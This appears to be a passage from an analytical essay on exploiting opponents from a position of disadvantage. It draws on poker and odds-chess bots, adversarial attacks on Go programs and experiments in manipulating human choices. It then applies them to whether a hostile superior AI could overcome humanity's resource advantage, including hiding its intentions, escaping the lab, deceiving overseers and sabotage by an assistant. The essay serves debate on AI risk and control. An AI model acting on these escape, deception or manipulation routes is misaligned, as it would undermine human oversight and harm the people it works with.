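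Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combined restricted responses with a fixed limit on exploitability. Their program starts with equilibrium play and records how often the opponent takes each action. It responds only to habits that differ from equilibrium play by more than chance would explain. Before using a new strategy, it calculates exactly how much that strategy could lose. If that exceeds the limit, it tries a smaller p.

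Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, with its limit set at 0.15 chips per hand. After 800 hands against 24 flawed opponents, it was gaining an average of 0.21 chips per hand. A program that played a best response to the same model half the time, and equilibrium otherwise, gained 0.23, but its exploitability reached 2.04. It has the same flaw as the 20 per cent paper mix, on a larger scale. With perfect knowledge of each opponent, a best response would have gained 1.17.

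Another test used a deceptive opponent that showed an obvious weakness, waited for the program to exploit it, and then switched to the perfect reply. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

The drawback is that the program is slow to confirm a habit. It needs about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind. Twelve of the opponents had small errors spread across many decisions. The program had begun to exploit one of these twelve opponents after 800 hands and seven after 5,000 hands.

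Hidden cards add to the difficulty because players who fold don't show what they held. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) estimates that, against a typical simulated opponent, a program can secure about three-quarters of the safely available gain from public information alone, and about 90 per cent with rough information about revealed hands.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, still called the effectiveness of opponent modeling in these games "quite limited". More recently, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker network to exploit opponents without computing a limit on its losses. They trained it against a varied pool of weak opponents and gave it the previous hands as input. It exploited kinds of weak players it hadn't met in training and did no worse against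 equilibrium opponents. Those tests don't establish the most it could lose to an opponent who set out to deceive it.

An odds bot relies on a model of people in general that its developers prepared beforehand, because it can't study one person for thousands of games before setting its first trap. It also lacks the kind of limit used in poker on how much a wrong model can hurt its results.

### Why exploitation is free in a lost position

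Poker programs limit how much they exploit opponents because exploitation can lower the result they are guaranteed. If a player's position is lost against perfect play, the guaranteed result is already a loss and can't get worse, so every strategy has an exploitability of 0. Even a full best response to a doubtful opponent model is therefore safe by the poker researchers' definition.

Lichess explains Leela's style with the principle that "to exploit someone, you have to become exploitable yourself". This is true in rock-paper-scissors, where leaving uniform play gives up a guaranteed expected payoff of 0. At queen odds, however, a perfect opponent wins whatever Leela does. The knight retreat that Lichess calls objectively bad makes the opponent's win easier, but it doesn't change the result against perfect play.

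The player can gamble freely only until the opponent makes a large enough mistake. If a blunder turns a lost position into a drawn one, the position's value rises from −1 to 0, and a gamble can then turn a draw into a loss. The gamble is still safe measured from the start of the game, because the player risks only the value gained from the opponent's mistake. But with a draw now available, the player should gamble only if the expected result is better than a draw.

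### When a failed trap still costs something

Nobody can prove that a complicated middlegame is lost, and a player who is slightly behind may be able to hold a draw. In the earlier example, the trap was worth 0.01 points if refuted and 0.60 if missed, and the quiet move was worth 0.05, so the trap was better at any miss rate above 6.8 per cent. If there is an even chance that the quiet move reaches a position the player can hold, its value rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. The trap is then better only if the opponent misses it more than about 45 per cent of the time, so setting it is a mistake at the 30 per cent rate assumed earlier.

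A bot that underestimates its own position will gamble when it should defend. This hardly matters at the start of a queen-odds game, but it matters whenever the bot has mostly caught up.

Even in a lost position, setting a trap can lower a bot's expected score against a fallible opponent. If the trap allows a forced checkmate, a person may find that more easily than a long technical win, because each check leaves few replies to consider. Suppose the bot can choose between a quiet move and such a trap, which have the same minimax value because both lose against perfect play. After the quiet move, the opponent wins a long endgame 80 per cent of the time and draws otherwise, so the bot's expected score is 0.10. After the trap, the opponent finds the mate 95 per cent of the time and loses otherwise, so the bot's expected score is only 0.05.

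A frequent opponent of LeelaQueenOdds noticed that it often allowed forced mates, even in the middlegame. Kaufman attributed this mostly to search-contempt's limit of 40 nodes for the opponent. Allowing a forced mate may sometimes be a good gamble, particularly when the person has little time left. At other times, it ends a game that Leela could have prolonged.

Setting a trap can also make it less effective in later games. Suppose the opponent has a 30 per cent chance of missing the refutation the first time, but remembers it afterwards. Using the original values, a bot that sets the same trap in ten games scores 0.187 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.277 points in total, while ten quiet moves would score 0.5. The best plan is to set the trap once and then play quietly, which scores 0.637 but requires the bot to keep a record of its opponent between games.

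The right amount of risk in a match depends on the score. In *Can a Weaker Player Win?*, Anselmi and Gaujal (2026) ask when a player who can choose an offensive or defensive style in each game, but loses on average with either, can still come out ahead over the match.

A two-game match shows how this can happen. Suppose the offensive style wins 45 per cent of games and loses 55, while the defensive style draws 90 per cent and loses 10. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, both styles average −0.1 per game. The player attacks in the first game, then defends if ahead and attacks again if behind. This plan wins the match about 40 per cent of the time, loses it about 30 per cent and ties the rest. An odds bot that treats every game separately would attack in the second game even when a draw would win the match.

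### How people adapt to the bots

Every move that keeps the win has the same minimax value, so the player with the extra piece can choose whichever leaves the bot the fewest chances. In Kaufman's discussion thread, one regular opponent of LeelaQueenOdds recommended accepting an exchange of bishop for knight in the opening even if it made the position slightly worse. The same player would give up the queen for less than its value if the simplified position was still winning, and would rather stop the bot's counterplay than try to punish a dubious move.

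Engine analysis often rated both sides 99 per cent accurate in these games, despite obviously inferior moves. Kaufman believes the measure ignores positions in which one side is more than ten pawns ahead. If so, it is of little use for judging queen-odds games that go well for the human, although it is still useful at knight and rook odds.

ArnieChipmunk and several clubmates, most of them rated 2200 or higher, lost their first games against LeelaQueenOdds. Some began to win after they switched to slightly slower games, kept the position simple and open, avoided weakening their king, and aimed for exchanges. At knight odds, where exchanges were hard to get, ArnieChipmunk gave back the extra knight for a pawn to reach an endgame that should still have been winning.

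ArnieChipmunk needed many attempts to win that endgame. *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes how Leela kept following the same plan, which wasn't the best defence according to Stockfish. The plan seemed to rely on human errors even in a simple endgame. Because Leela repeated it, ArnieChipmunk could correct one move at a time and try again until he won. The plan gave Leela good chances against someone new to the endgame, but a persistent opponent could gradually learn to beat it.

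ArnieChipmunk scored barely 1 per cent in almost 1,000 games at knight odds, but deliberately resigned most of them after a few moves because Leela hadn't chosen the desired opening. The score is therefore a poor measure of playing strength. This method requires access to the bot for a large number of games, and a tournament player can't resign dozens of games while waiting for a favourite position.

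Preparing a sharp opening is another way to avoid solving problems at the board. LeelaKnightOdds plays many ordinary openings, so some existing theory still applies. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, ArnieChipmunk chose the Philidor Countergambit, which begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5. It has a poor reputation in normal chess, but ArnieChipmunk had published an article on it and thought the absence of the queen's knight would hurt White. Leela entered a line in which Paul Morphy had invented a rook sacrifice in the nineteenth century. ArnieChipmunk still needed several attempts to win, and even a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns took dozens of moves to finish.

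Players can often draw against Leela by repeating moves, but a draw wasn't enough to win the queen-for-knight challenge. Jeffery Xiong, who won it, had already played many one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot and found them quite helpful, according to Leela Chess Zero. His practice evidently carried over to a different handicap and a slower game.

Practice helps some players less than others. According to Kaufman, the grandmaster David Paravyan had played several hundred games against the knight-odds bot by April 2025 and won five. A player who knows what the bot is likely to do still has to calculate accurately against it.

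### Opponents above and below the assumed strength

A person can adapt to a bot, but the bot's assumptions stay fixed. As of April 2025, the developers had trained the knight-odds and rook-odds bots together against the same simulated opponent of grandmaster strength. Leela predicts a poor result against a grandmaster when it is down a rook, so it readily takes a draw, but it plays on when down only a knight because it predicts a better result. Kaufman says it is much easier to draw against the rook-odds bot, although both are very difficult to beat.

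This caution loses points against weaker players. Suppose Leela's expected score against the assumed grandmaster is 0.35, so it accepts a repetition worth 0.50. If the opponent is actually a club player against whom Leela would average 0.90 by playing on, the draw loses 0.40 points.

The queen-odds bot learned against a much weaker simulated opponent, so it accepts draws less readily than the rook-odds bot. Its typical error is to underestimate a player stronger than the simulated one, who sees the mate that Leela evaluated as safe to allow or finds the refutation that a 40-node search missed.

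Kaufman suggested training the rook-odds bot against a weaker opponent. This should reduce unnecessary draws with club players but would also make the bot more likely to underestimate a grandmaster. Overestimating the weaker players was the safer mistake in Hamade and colleagues' team games, but that may not hold for a bot that starts a rook down.

### Adversarial policies in Go

A player can exploit an opponent very effectively without much general skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversarial policies, solely to defeat KataGo. The programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although they don't play Go well. They win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders.

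In the best-known attack, the cyclic attack, KataGo misjudges the safety of groups of stones that form a ring. The attack also worked, without further training, against other superhuman Go programs, so they must share the weakness to some extent. Human experts learned to use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a few tenths of a per cent of its training games from cyclic positions. The updated networks defended well against the original adversary, so an exploit that had won almost every game stopped working, and its users had little general skill to fall back on.

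The defence didn't last, because Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further and it won 47 per cent of games against an updated KataGo network from May 2023, which searched 4,096 visits per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new adversary that won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network. By then KataGo had trained on such positions for more than twice as long, and in this test it searched 65,536 visits per move. A human expert again reproduced the attacks.

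More search and more training against known attacks therefore didn't remove the weakness, although they forced the attackers to find new versions of the attack. Each time, the attackers could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo while their attacking program improved. ArnieChipmunk had a slower form of this advantage over Leela. An odds bot has this advantage only during training, against simulated people, and can't retrain between games when a real person finds the answer to the trap it uses most.

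## What a stronger agent needs to recover from a deficit

If an AI system more capable than people came into conflict with them, it might start with far fewer resources. People on both sides of the dispute over whether its intelligence could make up for this have used odds chess games to support their arguments.

### The argument about titotal's games

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a hostile, superior AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles thought discussing the details of the fight was pointless because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can expect to win. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they would have the world's armies, and the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. They might also have help from a less intelligent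 AI they could control.

titotal's general conclusion, that some advantage in resources is enough to defeat any intelligence, is hard to dispute. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, and no chess player can win with a bare king. How large the advantage has to be is another matter, and titotal admitted that the chess games say very little about it. By the beginners' count an extra queen is a 30 per cent advantage, but 30 per cent more people would not be nearly enough, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Secrets, new technology and betrayal also give a clever side options that chess doesn't.

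Many readers thought the games set only a lower bound on what a superior player can do, because Stockfish neither models its opponent nor trains for odds games. One added that titotal was the more adaptable player. titotal saw immediately that exchanging pieces would help, whereas Stockfish played as it always does. A hostile AI with general abilities would presumably adapt too, so people might need a larger advantage than the experiment suggests.

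Another reader proposed training a network on online games to predict a player's next move, and having an engine choose moves against those predictions. LeelaQueenOdds, which appeared later, uses a similar idea, and its results showed how low the bound had been. titotal's score gives Stockfish a performance rating of about 700 at queen odds, while LeelaQueenOdds breaks even in fast games with players rated around 2300 or 2400. Fast play may account for 500 points of the difference, which still leaves more than 1,000. Some of that comes from learning to play without a queen rather than from predicting opponents' moves, but the split hardly matters for this dispute, since a superior agent could learn to do both.

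The advantage people need therefore grew a great deal without any change in the rules, but it still has a limit. In the discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes losing several times at queen odds and giving up. The same person later beat the bot after about nine games when it started without its bishops and knights.

### Whether a threshold in chess means anything elsewhere

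Other critics thought both results were irrelevant because chess lacks most of what would decide a real conflict. In their view, the handicap that lets an amateur beat an engine is almost no guide to the advantage people would need in such a conflict.

In an odds game, both players know about the handicap and begin anyway, but a capable AI could hide its intentions, gather money and allies, and act only once it expected to win. Its developers could switch it off if they noticed the danger while it was still in the laboratory, but an army might come too late if it had already spread to other computers. Humans' superior resources would then matter only in the short period between the AI leaving the laboratory and spreading.

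One reader replied that this period could be long. A system can talk to many people without access to its own weights, the numbers that make up its network, and without them it can't copy itself to other computers. Escaping from that position would be a contest it starts at a disadvantage. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because it has to keep deceiving people who may be looking for signs of deception.

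Chess pieces can't change sides, either. The human side of a conflict would consist of governments, companies and individuals with different aims, and an AI could turn these groups against one another or take over some of their computers. A side may own far more resources than it can use. Chess players also take turns, so a faster engine can calculate more but gets no extra moves. Where there are no turns, a fast agent may act many times before its opponent responds.

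These differences mostly favour the more intelligent side, but the size of the world may not, because a larger contest can be harder for everyone to predict. Intelligence beyond a low level doesn't help in noughts and crosses but helps a great deal in chess, which suggests that it would help even more in the world as a whole. Yet even a very intelligent forecaster is unlikely to do much better than a meteorologist at predicting the weather on a given day next year. Physics also sets limits. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the ways of producing energy are so constrained that people would at least have considered whatever a superintelligence built.

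As critics point out, the numbers from chess don't carry over to other settings, because nobody can say how many soldiers or computers a queen is worth. But the odds bots also show one way to recover from a deficit, and researchers can ask whether the conditions that make it work exist elsewhere.

### Six conditions for recovery

An agent that starts at a disadvantage can recover by exploiting its opponent if:

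1. the opponent makes enough mistakes to cancel the deficit;
2. the agent can predict some of those mistakes;
3. it can obtain the data that this requires;
4. it can steer towards situations that make the mistakes more likely;
5. the opponent can't simplify the contest or leave it;
6. the agent can afford the attempts that fail.

The table compares the odds bots with an agent in a conflict that happens only once.

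| Condition | What the odds bots had | What a one-off conflict may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Enough mistakes | Dozens of decisions per game, often with seconds for each | Many decisions, or time pressure |
| Predictable mistakes | Networks that match over half of human moves | A tested model of how people act in such a conflict |
| Data | Millions of human games | Any records of similar conflicts |
| Steering | Every second move, on a board in full view | Control over what the opponent faces |
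| No way out | Rules that oblige the opponent to keep moving | Rules of any kind |
| Affordable failure | Over a million games, with nothing at stake for the bot | A second attempt |

### Mistakes and how far an agent can predict them

A stronger agent can't exploit mistakes its opponent doesn't make, so the handicap one player can give another shrinks towards zero as both approach perfect play. How far an agent can recover therefore depends on how far its opponent is from perfect play at the decisions that matter. A human chess player who is a queen ahead may face 70 decisions in a few minutes. A government or company deciding whether to shut down a suspicious system might face only a handful, with days to think and experts to consult. But it might be much worse at these decisions than the chess player is at chess, because it would have no practice.

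An agent can profit from mistakes without knowing what causes them. cosmobobak, who wrote an engine that ranks twelfth in the world, discusses a version of chess in which a random move occasionally replaces the one a player chose. They expect that a player would do best against Stockfish by taking these replacements into account only for Stockfish's moves, because the player would then steer towards positions where Stockfish has more opportunities to blunder.

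Suppose the opponent accidentally plays a random legal move 1 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of the legal moves in each position would throw away the advantage, the opponent has a 19 per cent chance of losing it this way at least once in 70 moves. The chance rises to 47 per cent if 90 per cent of the legal moves would. To steer toward positions with more losing moves, the agent needs only a good understanding of the game and no information about people.

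Knowing which mistakes people tend to make is worth more. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could learn to exploit human choices in laboratory tasks. Their method resembles the training of an odds network:

1. They trained a network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, until it could predict a person's next choice from what had happened so far.
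2. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play many times against this simulated person.
3. They tested the adversary on new people.

In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, winning either a cent or nothing each time. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from people with no preference.

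In simulated sessions, the adversary put several rewards on the target square early on. Once the simulated person had settled there, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing it. Some simulated people tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

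These tactics depended on having the right model. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value from its past rewards. The table shows how often each simulated opponent chose the target square.

| Adversary trained against | Playing against Q-learning | Playing against simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73% | 58% |
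| Simulated people | 55% | 76% |

Both adversaries used the same learning method and had the same control over the rewards. Against simulated people, the one with the wrong model shifted the result less than a third as far from 50 per cent as the other did. So a program that was good at exploiting one kind of learner was poor at exploiting another. Similarly, the chess programs in Hamade and colleagues' experiment did worse when a weakened Stockfish replaced Maia.

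A model that predicts well overall isn't necessarily the most useful one. In a security game, a defender divides a few guards among many targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. The usual approach is to fit a model that predicts attacks as accurately as possible, then calculate the best defence against it. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) compares this with training the model directly to produce a good defence, even if its predictions are less accurate. The data came from earlier experiments in which people played the attacker in 44 games with 8 targets and 3 guards, and 44 with 24 targets and 9 guards. Each game had 30 to 45 attacks.

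Training for a good defence gave the defender a higher expected score than training for accurate prediction. Donkers had found something similar in bao, where the probabilities that best predicted the opponent's moves didn't win the most games. However, the researchers calculated the scores from a model of the recorded attacks, and nobody attacked the new defences. The model also left out things that may have influenced the attackers, such as a target's position on the screen. Both methods allow for attackers who sometimes choose badly, so the comparison doesn't show how much a defender would lose by assuming perfect attackers.

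### Where the data would come from

The odds bots' opponent models come from the millions of games people have played online, but nobody has similar records of how people respond to a hostile AI.

Records of ordinary behaviour might be enough for an agent to model its opponents. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their simulated person for the two-square task on data from only 484 people, none of whom had faced the adversary. One of titotal's readers argued that an AI that has learned from most of what people have written starts with a large advantage in knowledge. Such an AI would know a great deal about how people negotiate, panic and deceive themselves, although it would not have a tested model of how they do so.

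Exploitation leads people into situations that ordinary records don't cover. Models of human chess have this problem in odds positions. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn of it, and kept their networks small partly to avoid it. In their task with two squares, about a quarter of the effect disappeared when the adversary was tested on real people instead of simulated ones. They suggest that the people in the training data may have differed from those in the test.

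They also propose fixing this by retraining the model on how people responded to the adversary and repeating the process, which they expect to work in most cases. The Leela developers are well placed to do this because people play the bots every day, but an agent in a one-off conflict has no second round to learn from.

An agent without enough data to learn a model of how people decide could use a psychological theory instead. *Learning to Lie* (2025) compares the two approaches. Teams of people worked with an AI assistant for 25 rounds. The assistant caused no trouble in the first 10 rounds, then tried to lower the team's score in the last 15. It planned its attack on 13 teams with a model learned from data, and on the other 12 with a cognitive model, a set of equations for how people form and revise judgements.

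The attacks using the cognitive model and the learned model both brought the average score below the level projected from the first 10 rounds, and the learned model did more damage. Its effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the cognitive model's could be (p = 0.12). The size of the damage is uncertain because only 25 teams took part and none had a harmless assistant throughout. The result still suggests that data on the task itself helps an attacker much more than general psychological knowledge does.

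An agent needs repeated encounters with an opponent to learn that opponent's habits. In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, programs played 50 rounds against each human attacker and tried to choose the best of four responses in each round. In some sessions, the attacker faced a new type of opponent after 30 rounds, which could make earlier observations misleading. In a conflict decided by one or two choices, an agent has no comparable history to learn from.

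Some information isn't available at any level of intelligence. An agent can't work out where a submarine is if nothing it can observe depends on the submarine's location, and it can't look up a decision that a government hasn't made yet. In chess, by contrast, the bot only has to guess what its opponent is thinking.

### Steering towards difficult situations

To make much use of predicting a mistake, an agent must be able to influence the situations its opponent faces. Otherwise it can only wait for the right one to come up. The adversary in the two-square task controlled every reward, which is more power than most parties to a conflict have. A chess bot has less control, but it makes every second move, and the rules limit the opponent's replies.

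In another task from Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary had much weaker control. Participants saw a series of 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for the common symbol but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the series. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about a participant's performance.

People made 9.5 errors on average when the symbols came in a random order, and a separate group of 139 people averaged 11.7 when the adversary chose the order. The adversary moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It didn't put them all there, because people who saw many in a short time would have become alert.

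That is 23 per cent more errors, without adding anything to the task or knowing anything about the individual. In a contest, the benefit depends on how many decisions the opponent makes. Suppose the opponent has a 1 per cent chance of a decisive error at each decision, and steering raises this to 1.23 per cent. Over 70 decisions, the chance of at least one decisive error rises from 51 to 58 per cent. Over five decisions, it rises from 4.9 to 6.0 per cent, which would seldom rescue an agent that is far behind.

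An agent with more control could cause larger increases, and the odds bots probably do. But in a short contest, even tripling the risk to 3 per cent per decision gives only a 14 per cent chance over five decisions, so the agent would first need to prolong the contest or give its opponent more decisions to make.

### Opponents who can simplify or leave

A chess player who is ahead can't leave the game but can simplify it by exchanging pieces. The near-beginner who beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights explains that exchanges work so well because once Leela has only a king and a rook, it has so few possible moves that a person can check their own position against each one.

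Outside chess, the side with more resources may have simpler options, such as cutting a connection, switching off a machine or refusing to negotiate. A chess player can't do anything similar without losing the game. But people might not use these options in time if they depended on the system, disagreed about the danger or didn't know that a contest had begun.

A chess player can sometimes reach a fortress, a position in which the opponent can't make progress. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes one in which White has extra rooks, but Black can draw by moving the king back and forth without capturing them. A beginner can see this, yet Stockfish rates White as winning until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule. Leela does no better with such positions.

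The essay mainly argues that an AI could defeat people without being better than them at everything, since Stockfish beats every human player despite its weakness with fortresses. The weakness rarely matters in ordinary chess because fortresses are rare and a human can seldom force one. A side with a large advantage in resources has more freedom to choose the kind of contest and could aim for the kind its opponent handles worst. It would first have to know about its opponent's weakness, as the human experts who beat superhuman Go programs did.

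When an opponent is free to leave, an agent may also persuade it to stay. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this with a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 units, for example, the trustee receives 30. Returning 10 leaves both players with 20, and returning nothing leaves the trustee with 30 and the investor with 10.

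People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Investors who expected a bad return could send nothing, so the adversary had to keep their trust while taking as much as it could. It had learned from 232 people whose trustee repaid them at random. These people generally sent more after a generous repayment.

The adversary made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone sent very little early on, it sometimes returned up to three-quarters of the money to encourage a larger investment. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had. A second adversary, trained to equalize the players' earnings, reduced the gap between them, so the same technique can also serve the opponent's interests.

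The freedom to leave therefore protects only people who notice that they should leave. Some people have trouble leaving even a contest they keep losing. One player, rated about 2100 on Lichess, needed more than 50 games to beat LeelaQueenOdds for the first time at one minute plus one second per move. The player found the games addictive because each loss felt like a win spoiled by one silly mistake.

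### The cost of failed attempts

LeelaQueenOdds can set a trap that fails 19 times out of 20, lose those games and start again. An agent in a real conflict may reveal itself the first time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the contest with probability q. If the agent can otherwise keep trying, its overall chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

If p is 5 per cent and every failed attempt ends the contest, the agent's overall chance of success is 5 per cent. That chance rises to 9.5 per cent if half of its failures end the contest, and to 34 per cent if one in ten does. Even a strong opponent with few weaknesses is therefore in danger if it usually overlooks failed attempts or lets them pass.

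Researchers in AI control, who want to get useful work from AI systems that may be hostile by restricting and monitoring them, rely on this difference. According to a well-known statement of the approach quoted in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, human testers playing a hostile AI can try an attack, learn from its failure and try again. A real system may be much worse off if it gets caught. It may also know less about the safeguards, and without memory of earlier attempts, it can't learn even from failures that nobody noticed.

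The blog post describes odds chess as a tiny version of this situation, but its author doesn't think it settles the dispute over control. The author mostly agrees with supporters of control about how likely a system of nearly human ability is to escape, but disagrees with them about what happens afterwards. The author expects people to find it very hard to tell good AI-generated research from research that only looks good, and to keep building more capable systems whenever the results disappoint them. Chess results provide no evidence for or against either prediction.

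An agent can replace some real attempts with simulated ones. The adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments were never trained against people, yet their tactics worked on participants who had not faced them before. This is the best evidence that exploitation doesn't always need repeated attempts against the real opponent. However, the tasks were simple, the stakes were a few cents, and the researchers had data from people doing the same tasks.

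In a one-off conflict, the opponent also has no chance to practice against the stronger agent. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 describes losing the first few games to LeelaQueenOdds, then gradually learning how to play against it. After about 70 games at five minutes plus three seconds per move, the player had won more than half.

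People could prepare if they knew their own weaknesses. CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, expects the experiments to help people detect and avoid patterns in their choices that others could exploit. How much practice helped them would depend, as it does for the adversary, on how closely it resembled the real situation.

### Estimates in both directions

Results from sound play understate what a superior agent can do from behind. At queen odds they were off by more than 1,000 rating points, and a bot could do better still than LeelaQueenOdds. LeelaQueenOdds models people in general, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a better bot would study each player's past games to predict that person's mistakes. If we measure how large an advantage people need by testing one program, a better program will probably raise the figure.

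A stronger player doesn't automatically have what it needs to exploit an opponent. Stockfish reliably beats Leela when both start with all their pieces, but Leela does far better than Stockfish against people when the engine starts without its queen. Leela's developers had to add the training and search that made this possible. A general AI might organise the training and search for itself, which a chess engine can't do. It would still have to find the data and gain enough influence over events, and intelligence would help with these but wouldn't guarantee success.

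One could estimate an agent's chances by giving each of the six conditions a probability and multiplying them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all six would hold 26 per cent of the time. This estimate would often be too low, because meeting one condition can partly make up for missing another. An agent needs no data about people to beat an opponent who makes many random mistakes, and an accurate simulation reduces the number of real attempts the agent needs.

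The estimate could also be too high, because a single condition can decide the result. An opponent who recognises the danger early and can end the contest at once doesn't need an extra queen, and a very large advantage is little help to people who don't know they should use it. An estimate based only on the two sides' intelligence and resources leaves out how many chances people will have to make mistakes, and how many failures the agent can survive while it waits for those mistakes.
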